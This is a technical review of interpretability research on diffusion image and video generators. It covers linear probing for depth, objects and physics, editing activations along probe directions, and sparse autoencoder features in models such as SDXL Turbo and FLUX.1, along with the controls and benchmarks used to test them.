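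The random-weight baseline shows that a probe with a thousand weights can't extract depth from the activations of an untrained network of the same shape. The autoencoder baseline is more informative, because it shows that depth is hard to read linearly from the latent even when the picture is finished. Neither baseline rules out shortcuts such as using a patch's height in the frame. A linear probe could predict depth fairly well by combining height with features for "sky" (far away) and "face" (usually near). Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that the object probes had learned to pick out particular kinds of object, because the pictures contained people, vehicles, furniture, animals and machinery. That argument is reasonable for the object mask but weaker for depth, much of which could be predicted from a few broad categories. A better test would compare the same kind of object at different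 distances.

### Moving the object

Chen and colleagues next tried to change the picture through the probe. They took the object mask of a test picture and moved it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Starting again from the same prompt and the same noise, they stopped the network at a chosen layer and computed how the probe's error against the moved mask depended on each entry of the activations:

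$$g = \frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}\big(p(h),\, d'\big)}{\partial h}$$

Here $p$ is the probe, whose weights stay fixed, $d'$ is the moved mask and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The researchers repeatedly changed the activations to reduce the error until the probe's prediction matched the moved mask, then let the network continue. They made these changes in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's second half, during the first five steps. Later changes could not effectively move the object.

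Each of the 371 test pictures had five moved masks, giving 1,855 attempts. TRACER's mask of the new picture had a median Dice overlap of 0.69 with the target. The mask of the unedited picture already overlapped the target by 0.46, because a large object moved by 100 pixels still covers much of its old area. For depth, the researchers moved the whole depth map and changed all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median RMSE against the target was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited picture.

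These large effects are strong evidence that the edited activations have something to do with layout. However, the baseline is no edit. Showing that the probe's direction is special would require a comparison with an equally large edit in another direction, and matched random edits have become a standard check on steering. The edit also doesn't follow the probe's direction exactly. For the object probe, the gradient at each patch is a multiple of a single vector, but Chen and colleagues applied it with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every entry separately. Activation entries where that vector is small can therefore change almost as much as those where it is large.

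In a smaller experiment, they copied an object's depth map to a second place in the picture and made the copy increasingly distant. A second object appeared there and looked blurrier or smaller as its depth increased. The blur is interesting because the depth label did not specify it. The smaller size is weaker evidence because they had shrunk the distant object in the label to match perspective. They edited these labels by hand and report only example pictures.

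### Directions in the bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), Kwon, Jeong and Uh instead searched for directions by their effect on the picture. They used networks that each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, and worked on the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, where the grid is smallest. They called the space of these activations h-space. For an attribute such as smiling, they trained a small network to change the activations so that the finished picture better matched a description, as measured by CLIP. They used the changed activations only for the model's guess at the clean picture, and the original ones for the rest of the denoising step. When both parts used the changed activations, the effects largely cancelled.

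The changes behaved much like directions. The same change had roughly the same effect on different pictures, a larger multiple of it had a stronger effect, and it worked consistently across denoising steps. Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, then found some directions without using any description. They computed the principal components of h-space, the directions along which its activations vary most, and found that some matched recognisable properties of a face.

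They also used a method closer to probing, in which an attribute classifier labelled generated faces and the labels gave the direction. Attributes that tend to occur together cause trouble here. If older people in the sample wear glasses more often, the direction for glasses will also add years. Haas and colleagues removed the overlap by projection. With $v$ for glasses and $u$ for age,

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u,$$

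so that $v'$ is perpendicular to the age direction.

Unlike a probe's direction, an h-space direction comes with evidence that adding it changes the picture. But Kwon and colleagues selected their changes for that effect, so the unaltered model may produce smiles in some other way. Some properties, such as depth, can also be read more accurately outside the bottleneck, which diffusion transformers don't have. At the last step, Chen and colleagues got a depth RMSE of 0.59 at the bottleneck and 0.47 in the best of the next three self-attention layers, although the bottleneck's 8 by 8 grid may simply be too coarse for a detailed depth map.

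### Speed and gravity in video generators

Much recent probing concerns video. The large open video generators are diffusion transformers, like most newer image generators, and a simulator can label properties of motion exactly. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) rendered 200 short videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown object. They added noise to the encoded videos, ran Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 on the noisy versions, and fitted linear probes to the activations. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

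At the highest noise level, probes on the models' input did no better than chance, but probes on the activations recovered the speed and direction of the rolling ball. As the noise fell, the input probes caught up on speed and direction, but they never caught up on gravity, which varied across the thrown-object videos. A probe on the part of a clean latent that covers one moment predicted gravity with an $R^2$ of only 0.07 to 0.12, while probes on the activations for the same moment reached 0.41 to 0.81. Since gravity shows only in how the speed changes, the network must have combined information from several moments and stored some of the result at each one.

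The information was concentrated on the object. Averaging the activations over a small disc around it, covering 1 to 2% of the frame's positions, gave better predictions than averaging over all of them. A disc of the same size elsewhere did worse, though one that mirrored the object's movement on the other side of the frame still carried some information about direction.

Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the probes had learned the physics or just the particular scene. They replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor, moved the camera or added more balls. They kept each probe's weights and readjusted only the scale and offset of its output on ten new videos. The median $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan, from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX and from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora had matched the others on most properties in the original scenes at low noise, so a probe that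 scores well on held-out videos of the same kind may not have found anything general.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested instead for whether a video is physically possible. The test videos came in pairs, such as one where an object continues to exist behind a screen and one where it vanishes. To get activations for a real video, Esmati and colleagues ran the generator backwards from the clean latent to noise in 100 steps. Linear probes on the smallest generator, a version of Wan, classified individual videos correctly 81% of the time on average. V-JEPA 2, which is trained to predict missing content, reached 71%, the best result among the dedicated video encoders compared. Kneifl and colleagues note that Punzo and colleagues ranked V-JEPA first, so the order is unsettled. A linear probe on the clean latent scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues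 concluded that the diffusion network itself constructs the signal, and that these models encode more about physics than their generated videos show.

### Comparing the activations with the model's own estimate

The activations are computed from the noisy latent, the prompt and any conditioning picture, so they can't contain information about the outside world that is missing from all of these inputs. But the computation can put the information in the inputs into a form that a simple probe can use.

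Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, makes this argument and applies it to the output as well. At every denoising step, the network computes its estimate of the finished sample from its activations. If a probe on the activations beats a simple reading of the estimate, the estimate may still contain the property in a form that needs a better reading. To find knowledge that the model really does not show, one has to read both equally well and measure what the activations add:

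$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate and layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate}).$$

Ghorbani tested this on diffusion models that generate human movement as joint positions, where balance and the rate of fall can be computed exactly. In the main model, MDM, after a fifth of the denoising steps, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the balance of the final movement with an $R^2$ of 0.84. Linear probes reached 0.72 on the model's estimate of the final movement at that step and 0.38 on the noisy input. Other studies infer hidden knowledge from this pattern. But Ghorbani also tuned small neural networks as well as linear probes on each source, and gave those that used the estimate a few physical quantities computed from it. The estimate then reached 0.89 and the layer 0.86. Combining the two also gave 0.89, no better than the estimate alone. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani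 planted an artificial signal in the layer, and the method found it.

The exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, which a probe predicted better with the layer's activations than without them, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 against 0.35. This gain shrank to 0.04 after two fifths of the steps and to under 0.02 after three fifths. In a second model, MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025 and did not appear in every refit. For a short while, the activations seem to hold information about the fall rate that is not yet in the estimate.

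Ghorbani also returned to the videos of possible and impossible events. The latent baseline of Esmati and colleagues averaged over all frames, which removes most of what distinguishes a vanishing object from a stationary one. Ghorbani divided the frame into a 4 by 4 grid and measured the size of the change in each cell from one frame to the next. A linear probe on these numbers picked the possible video of a pair 78% of the time, so the latent already contained the signal. The generator may make it much easier to read, though, since Ghorbani's best score on single videos was only 62%.

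This preprint is by one researcher, who added several of the analyses after seeing the first results, and it covers body movement and video. Its argument applies equally to pictures, though, and weakens one part of the Stable Diffusion study. Chen and colleagues ran TRACER and MiDaS on the decoded noisy latent, which neither tool was built to handle. They did not decode the model's estimate of the clean picture, which might have shown the hotel room well before step 11. This does not affect their finding that depth is readable by step 5, but it is still unclear whether depth is present in the activations earlier than in the estimate.

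Such comparisons also depend on the size of the training set. In Ghorbani's pilot study, with 64 prompts, balance computed directly from the estimate beat the best layer probe, but the probe did better with more prompts. A probe with hundreds of weights needs many varied examples, and patches from the same picture are not independent.

### Counting

Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects, so it would be useful to know whether they encode the number. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tests this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without training a probe. The test adds noise to a picture containing a known number of objects, then has the model denoise it under two prompts that differ in the number, to see which gives the lower error. Where noise made up 91 to 98% of the mixture, the error for pictures of two objects was lower with "two" than with "four" in 81 to 92% of cases,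 and the error for pictures of four was lower with "four" in 86 to 96%. At pure noise, where nothing of the picture is left, the error tended to be lower with "four" for both kinds of picture. The model's predictions therefore depend on the number of objects very early in generation, at least when that number is small.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how learned features inside a diffusion transformer affect one another, reports a feature that becomes more active as the number of objects grows. Strengthening the features for larger number words produced more objects, but the counts didn't match the words. When prompts asked for five objects, strengthening "four" gave about five and a half on average, and strengthening "five" gave more than six. A linear probe for number could score well on a representation like this, which distinguishes few from many, even if the model has no exact count.

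### How much of the result comes from the probe?

The oldest worry about probes is that they may learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for language models. For a task such as labelling parts of speech, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity:

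$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Popular probes on the language model ELMo were not selective. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy could also change a conclusion. For parts of speech, probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer, but much less selective.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs baselines but object to this one. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise the labels, and the task no longer resembles language. They think researchers should use the best probe they can find and ask how much a representation adds over a baseline. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum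 Description Length*, prefer to measure how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy.

Patches don't recur from picture to picture as words do, so a probe tested on new pictures gains little from memorising old ones. For the same reason, shuffled labels are a weaker check than a control task. Kneifl and colleagues found that probes fitted to shuffled labels did no better than chance on held-out videos. This rules out errors such as leakage between training and test data, but gives little evidence about whether probes use shortcuts. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign each kind of object an arbitrary depth, such as 3 for every goat and 7 for every barn. If a probe could predict these values in new pictures, it could also have predicted real depth partly by recognising objects.

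The objection is stronger for larger probes, which can compute much of the geometry themselves. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) uses a probe with four transformer blocks that exchange information within and between frames, and *Geometry Forcing* (2025) trains a full depth-prediction head on a frozen video model. In *Unleashing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Visual Perception*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2023) continued training Stable Diffusion's U-Net itself, together with a new prediction head, and set a record for estimating depth in photographs of rooms. Their result shows that the generator is a good starting point for a depth estimator, but it can't show what the generator encoded before this extra training.

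### Decodable without being needed

A probe may also find a property that a network encodes but does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover linguistic properties that the task did not require, and much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In synthetic data, probes could decode even a property that varied as random noise, with accuracy well above chance.

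A picture generator could get sizes and overlaps right without using depth, for example through a learned tendency to draw barns small behind animals, so it may not need depth any more than those networks needed their linguistic properties. The usual way to test whether a model uses a property is to intervene on its activations, as Chen and colleagues did. Kneifl and colleagues steered the direction of a rolling ball, starting from noise that normally produced a leftward roll. In all three models, pushing the activations along the probe's rightward direction reversed the roll more often than a prompt asking for a rightward roll did. As a control, they pushed along the leftward direction, which reversed no rolls, but the ball was already going left, so this control was almost certain to succeed. They could not usefully steer any other property, including speed and gravity, which their probes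 had read so well.

Esmati and colleagues found that the probe worked best at block 22 of 30 in Wan, but adding noise to the activations harmed physical plausibility most in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. The layer with the best probe score is therefore not necessarily the place to intervene. Block 22 may still matter, because noise added to an early block affects every later block, and a probe also judged the plausibility.

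### Whose labels?

When another model makes the labels, the probe learns that model's errors too. If MiDaS judges distance partly by height in the picture, a probe that does the same will score higher. Chen and colleagues also used TRACER and MiDaS to judge the edited pictures, so the same error could affect both the fitting and the test. They also dropped every picture in which TRACER found no object. The errors are probably too small to explain a Dice overlap of 0.85, but they make small differences between layers hard to interpret. Simulated videos avoid this problem, but each label belongs to a video that the researchers supplied. The activations therefore come from a noised copy of that video, not from the model generating a video from noise.

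Researchers still have to think of a property before they can probe for it. A researcher who labels depth will learn nothing about shadows or reflections. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) loosens this restriction by training a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from activations recorded during generation. Some questions are about things the prompt specified, such as what a person is repairing. Others are about details the prompt left open and the generator filled in. These are a more useful test because the prompt alone can't supply the correct answer. Users can ask about properties that nobody labelled individually, but they still have to think of the questions. A language model is also an extremely strong probe that has already learned what pictures tend to contain, so it could guess many details from the few it reads in the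 activations.

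## How does a sparse autoencoder find features that nobody named?

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't have to choose a property in advance. The SAE splits the activations into candidate features, and the researchers then work out what each one represents. Surkov and colleagues, for example, show one feature from SDXL Turbo that responds to the stems of glasses and another that responds to the edges of roofs.

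### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts, each little more than a matrix. The encoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of coefficients $s$, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c)\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

The encoder's matrix gives every feature a score for this activation. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, which training keeps at length 1. The rebuilt activation $h'$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's coefficient, plus the constant $b$. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$ over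 millions of activations.

The dictionary usually has several times more features than the activation has dimensions, so without the limit of $k$ features the SAE could copy every activation exactly and would learn nothing. Earlier SAEs enforced sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced this penalty with TopK in SAEs trained on OpenAI's language models, partly because the penalty makes coefficients too small. Suppose a single feature with coefficient 2 would rebuild an activation perfectly. If the SAE gives that feature coefficient $s$, the penalised loss is $(2-s)^2+\lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the coefficient would be 1.8 instead of 2. TopK avoids this and lets researchers set the number of active features directly.

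An SAE also has separate directions for detecting a feature and for rebuilding it, which are easy to confuse when using a linear probe. In the earlier example, the activation's first entry is depth plus brightness and its second is brightness alone. An ideal SAE would detect depth with the encoder weights (1, −1) and rebuild it along the decoder direction (1, 0). When researchers steer with an SAE feature, they add the decoder direction to the activation.

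### A dictionary with three entries

Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary contains the directions $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(0,1)$ and $f_3=(0.6,0.8)$. There are at least two exact ways to rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6):

$$1.2\,f_1 + 1.6\,f_2 \;=\; (1.2,\,1.6) \;=\; 2\,f_3$$

If $k=1$, the autoencoder can use only one feature, so it can't combine $f_1$ and $f_2$. Using $f_1$ alone leaves a squared error of 2.56 and $f_2$ alone leaves 1.44, while $f_3$ with a coefficient of 2 leaves none. The older penalty is also lower for $f_3$, because its coefficient is 2 and those of $f_1$ and $f_2$ add up to 2.8.

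The encoder computes all the scores in one pass rather than trying out these combinations, so training has to make the right features score highest. Gao and colleagues start with the encoder's rows equal to the decoder's columns. With no constants, the three scores are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so for $k=1$ the encoder picks $f_3$ with exactly the right coefficient. For $k=2$ it would also keep $f_2$ and rebuild (1.2, 3.2), which is badly wrong because it counts the overlap between $f_2$ and $f_3$ twice. Training reduces such errors by changing the encoder's weights and constants.

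Suppose $f_1$ stands for "white" and $f_2$ for "goat". The third direction is then something like "white goat", and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the network added two properties or stored a single combined one. If the training pictures contain many white goats, an SAE with room in its dictionary can lower its error by giving white goats their own entry, even if the network handles colour and animal separately.

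### What the method assumes

The method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) calls this superposition hypothesis the core assumption behind SAEs. The method also assumes that the sparsest accurate description of an activation is the meaningful one, which is much less secure, as the white goat example suggests. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with $k=1$ and an unlimited dictionary, which could store a separate direction for every possible activation and so reconstruct them all perfectly without finding any structure.

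Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second assumption on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The true features of real networks are unknown, so for those they compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour. These results don't prove that the trained features are arbitrary, but they show that the usual scores, including most of those below, differ little between a learned dictionary and a partly random one.

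### Features that never switch on

A feature can learn only when it makes the top $k$. If it falls behind early in training, its coefficient is always zero, the loss does not depend on its decoder direction, and nothing pulls it back. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million training examples, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% of features dead. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. The SAE takes the error left over from the normal reconstruction, $e = h-h'$, and tries to rebuild it as $\hat e$ from the highest-scoring dead features:

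$$L = \lVert h-h'\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$$

The dead features are now trained to reconstruct what the active ones leave out. With this loss and the matched starting weights, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead. Surkov and colleagues used the same method for SDXL Turbo, with 256 dead features at a time and $\alpha = 1/32$, and ended up with no dead features.

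The auxiliary loss can fail to prevent dead features in diffusion transformers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of FLUX.1, and more than 99% of the features died with or without the auxiliary loss. A few dozen directions hold most of the variance in that stream, so an SAE can reach a fairly low reconstruction error by representing only those directions. Shabalin and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations before training so that every direction had the same variance, which brought the share of dead features below 30%.

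An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly while leaving most of its features unused. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, varying the layer, the design and how the activations were prepared. One SAE reached an explained variance of 0.9997 while using 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the average activation beforehand generally led the SAEs to use more of their features.

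### Four dictionaries for SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper is still the most detailed SAE study of an image generator. To choose where to train their SAEs, they switched off each of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention transformer blocks in turn and looked at how images from five prompts changed. They picked four blocks near the middle of the U-Net. Switching off down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Switching off up.0.1 removed most of the colour and texture. The effects of up.0.0 and mid.0 were subtler, and those of mid.0 were hard to describe.

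Surkov and colleagues ran 1.5 million captions through the model in one-step mode and saved the update that each block made to the residual stream. Each picture has 16 by 16 patches, so this gave 384 million vectors per block. They trained a separate SAE for each block and used it at every patch. Most of their dictionaries have 5,120 features, four times the length of an activation. The table shows the percentage of variance explained for several settings. Its last column gives the LPIPS distance between normal pictures and pictures made by replacing the block's update with the reconstruction from an SAE with 10 active features out of 5,120.

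| Block | 5 of 5,120 active | 10 of 640 active | 10 of 5,120 active | 20 of 5,120 active | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8 | 62.8 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 57.2 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 67.1 | 74.2 | 0.15 |

Larger dictionaries and more active features both improve reconstruction, but SAEs with ten active features per patch still miss between a quarter and two fifths of the variation. The block down.2.1 has the best reconstruction, yet replacing its real update with the reconstruction damages the picture most. Presumably this is because so much of the picture depends on that block. The result is another reason not to judge an SAE by explained variance alone. Surkov and colleagues later used SAEs with 160 active features for their main benchmark, but most of the individual features they illustrate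 come from the earlier SAEs with ten.

### Feature maps and how to switch a feature on

Running the encoder at all 256 patches gives each feature a 16 by 16 grid of coefficients, called its feature map. It looks like an attention map, but it doesn't require a word. Its values also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a feature that is absent from the picture can be zero everywhere.

To switch feature $j$ on in part of a picture, a user marks the region, and the program adds the feature's decoder direction $f_j$ to the block's update there:

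$$\Delta'_{xy} = \Delta_{xy} + \alpha\,M_{xy}\,f_j$$

Here $\Delta_{xy}$ is the update at the patch in position $(x,y)$, $M_{xy}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ removes the feature. The program never replaces the update with the SAE's reconstruction, so it keeps any information the dictionary fails to capture. The same edits worked without retraining in the model's four-step setting and in ordinary Stable Diffusion XL.

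The ordinary model uses classifier-free guidance, and its formula shows why the same edit has little effect when made in both passes. If $v_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $v_\varnothing$ the one without it and $w$ the guidance scale, the model follows

$$\tilde v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing).$$

Suppose adding a feature changes a prediction by $\delta$. If the program adds it in both passes, the difference in brackets stays the same and $\tilde v$ changes by only $\delta$. If the program adds it in the prompted pass alone, $\tilde v$ changes by $w\delta$. If it also subtracts the feature in the other pass, the change is $(2w-1)\,\delta$, or $13\delta$ when $w=7$. This is only approximate, because the two passes won't respond to an edit in exactly the same way, but it fits what Surkov and colleagues saw. When they added a tiger-texture feature in both passes, no stripes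 appeared even at twice the strength that worked in the prompted pass alone. They got the best results by adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other.

They also gave the model an empty prompt and replaced a block's entire update with a single feature, scaled up to make up for the missing ones. Features from down.2.1 often produced recognisable things related to the pictures that normally activate them, while features from up.0.1 produced textures.

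### RIEBench

A gallery of striking edits can be very selective, so Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same with "pig". The model generates both pictures from the same noise. An automatic segmentation tool, Grounded SAM2, outlines the bunny and the pig. The program then generates the bunny picture again, this time adding features from inside the pig's outline and subtracting features from inside the bunny's. To decide which features to move, it ranks them by how much their share of the total changes between the two regions:

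$$\gamma_j = \frac{s_j^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_j^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Here $s_j^{\text{pig}}$ is the average coefficient of feature $j$ over the patches in the pig's outline. The program adds the features at the top of the ranking and subtracts those at the bottom.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an editing benchmark, and cover nine kinds of edit. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept the 296 pairs in which the model had drawn what the prompts asked for and the outlines were right. The last column of the table gives the block that supplied the most features for each kind of edit.

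| Edit | Example | Pairs | Main block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | bunny to pig | 36 | up.0.0 |
| Add object | flowers in a woman's hair | 27 | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | laptop from a table | 43 | up.0.0 |
| Change content | calm woman to laughing woman | 21 | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | dog lying down to dog jumping | 20 | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | black raven to white raven | 30 | up.0.1 |
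| Change material | young man to robot | 26 | up.0.1 |
| Change background | woods to city | 46 | up.0.1 |
| Change style | photograph to pixel art | 47 | up.0.1 |

Each edit gets two scores: the new picture's CLIP similarity to the other prompt ("pig") and its LPIPS distance from the original picture. Moving more features, or moving them more strongly, usually improves the first score and worsens the second, so each method produces a curve. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with two alternatives, moving individual neurons from the same blocks (51,200 per block) and activation steering. Activation steering adds the pig's update inside the outline and subtracts the bunny's, without splitting either into features.

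For eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity than neurons or plain steering at the same LPIPS distance. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Neurons did worse but still covered a good range, and plain steering was highly effective. As the program moves more SAE features at normal strength, the result approaches plain steering, because all the features together add up to nearly the whole update. Good results with many features therefore show little about any one of them. SAE features can also move part of an update and produce a cleaner edit than neurons do, which is better evidence for the dictionary.

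RIEBench doesn't include a dictionary of random directions in its comparisons, and adding one would be valuable given the results of Korznikov and colleagues. The benchmark also requires the finished pig picture to choose features, so it tests whether features carry visual content from one picture to another, but not whether someone looking for a "pig" feature could find it.

### Do the blocks have different jobs?

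The blocks seem to specialise. Features from up.0.0 were selected most often for edits to objects and their details, and features from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style. Features from mid.0 and down.2.1 were selected much less often. The result for down.2.1 is odd, because switching that block off rearranges the picture, and Surkov and colleagues found its features among the most powerful when they edited by hand. The design of the benchmark may be partly responsible. The two pictures in a pair share their noise and nearly all of their prompt, so they often share their composition too, and features that are equally strong in both rank low. Features are also ranked by their coefficients, regardless of how much they change the picture.

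Other measurements support the picture of up.0.1 as a block for surfaces. When it runs alone on an empty prompt, a typical feature of this block gives an image with a CLIP similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture". Photographs of real textures score 0.18, and images from random prompts 0.13. Its features also respond to areas of more uniform colour than those of the other three blocks, although the difference is modest. Edits to it stay local: at a strength of −10, pixels inside the area where the feature was active changed by 125 on a scale that runs to 765, and pixels outside it by 27. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116. (The paper's text and the caption of its table disagree on which number is inside and which outside, and these figures follow the text.)

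The role of mid.0 is less clear. Several of its features follow position within an object or within the frame, such as the lower right of a face or the left border of the main object. These features led Surkov and colleagues to test whether the activations encode a patch's position, which the model is never explicitly given. Linear probes on the input to the four blocks identified a patch's row and column with 96 to 99% accuracy. A depth probe on this model could therefore use a patch's height in the frame as a shortcut for estimating depth.

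On this evidence, Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, mid.0 adds some more abstract information, up.0.0 fills in details and up.0.1 finishes colour, texture and style. They call this a preliminary hypothesis, and that caution seems justified.

### How features get their names

An SAE's features are numbered but not named, so researchers interpret each one by looking at the images that activate it most. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Revelio*, using SAEs trained on photographs, with each photograph's activations averaged over all patches. On photographs of pets, features from the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the frame, while features from a later layer grouped them by breed. On Caltech-101, which contains very different kinds of object, the bottleneck separated the kinds best, and the later layer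 had features for things like sketches and white backgrounds. The features an SAE appears to contain therefore depend on the images used as well as on the network.

Inspecting thousands of features one by one takes too long, so researchers use vision-language models to describe them. Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o a few pictures in which a feature was inactive, a series in which it became steadily more active, and the five in which it was most active. They also supplied copies with the inactive regions faded out, and asked for a description of at most 15 words. The names for features in the down.2.1 block included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The descriptions for the other three blocks, whose effects are subtler, weren't good enough to use.

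Surkov and colleagues checked whether pictures that strongly activate the same feature in down.2.1 resemble each other. Such pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt, so the features do pick out groups of related pictures. To test the names, they generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to each feature's name. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures and on more than a tenth of the image in 40%, compared with 6% and 0.3% for random pictures. A name like "Eyewear" is therefore a fair guide to where a feature may be active, but the feature could easily be inactive in a picture of glasses. Surkov and colleagues point out that imprecise names or pictures that don't follow their captions may explain the misses.

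Shabalin and colleagues test names more directly. In their system for FLUX.1, one copy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is given pictures with the active regions marked in blue and writes an explanation. A second copy is given a single picture and judges whether it fits the explanation. By this measure, SAE features were easier to explain than neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. But we can learn little from the score about what sort of feature it is. Shabalin and colleagues also tried dictionaries made of actual activations picked from the data, and these got scores similar to the SAE's even though they tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's features represented more concrete things such as hats and faces. Gao and colleagues describe another weakness of such tests in their work on language models. The explanation "stop" scored highly for a feature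 that responded only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", because an explanation that is too broad still covers every case in which the feature is active.

Tinaz and colleagues don't use language models to name features. They object that these models miscount, misjudge spatial relations and describe objects that aren't there, that their answers change with the wording of the question, and that the cost limits each name to a few dozen pictures. They instead use standard vision tools to outline and label every object in a large set of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. A feature gets an object's label if its feature map overlaps the object's outline well enough, so each feature ends up with a list of objects. This method scales well and ties each name to a place in the picture. However, the labels can only be things that the vision tools recognise. A feature for soft light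 from the left would get a list of whatever objects tend to be lit that way, or no label.

Xu and colleagues find features by comparing a text query with the image patches that activate each feature. For each feature, they take the 64 images where it responds most strongly and cut out a small patch around the strongest response in each. SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a common space much as CLIP does, converts the patches to vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. A user can then type "red dress" and get the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. Since that search may return a feature for dresses in general, the user can instead subtract the vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" and search with the difference. The user can also inspect the patches, which makes a poor match easy to spot. This method can't find features that respond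 in fewer than 64 images, and in the SAE with an explained variance of 0.9997, only 0.5% of the sampled features responded in at least that many.

### Dictionaries for the prompt

Some SAEs for image generators are trained only on activations from the text encoder. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) uses the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, and its SAE has 3,072 features, of which 32 are active for each token. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. *SAEdit* (2025) uses the final output of T5 because the diffusion transformer receives those exact vectors.

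This has practical advantages. Many generators share a few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several of them. Features are also easy to select. Kim and Ghadiyaram run a phrase such as "nudity" through the encoder, see which features it activates, and add or subtract those features in the user's prompt, mainly to keep unwanted content out of pictures:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\, s(x_C)\big)$$

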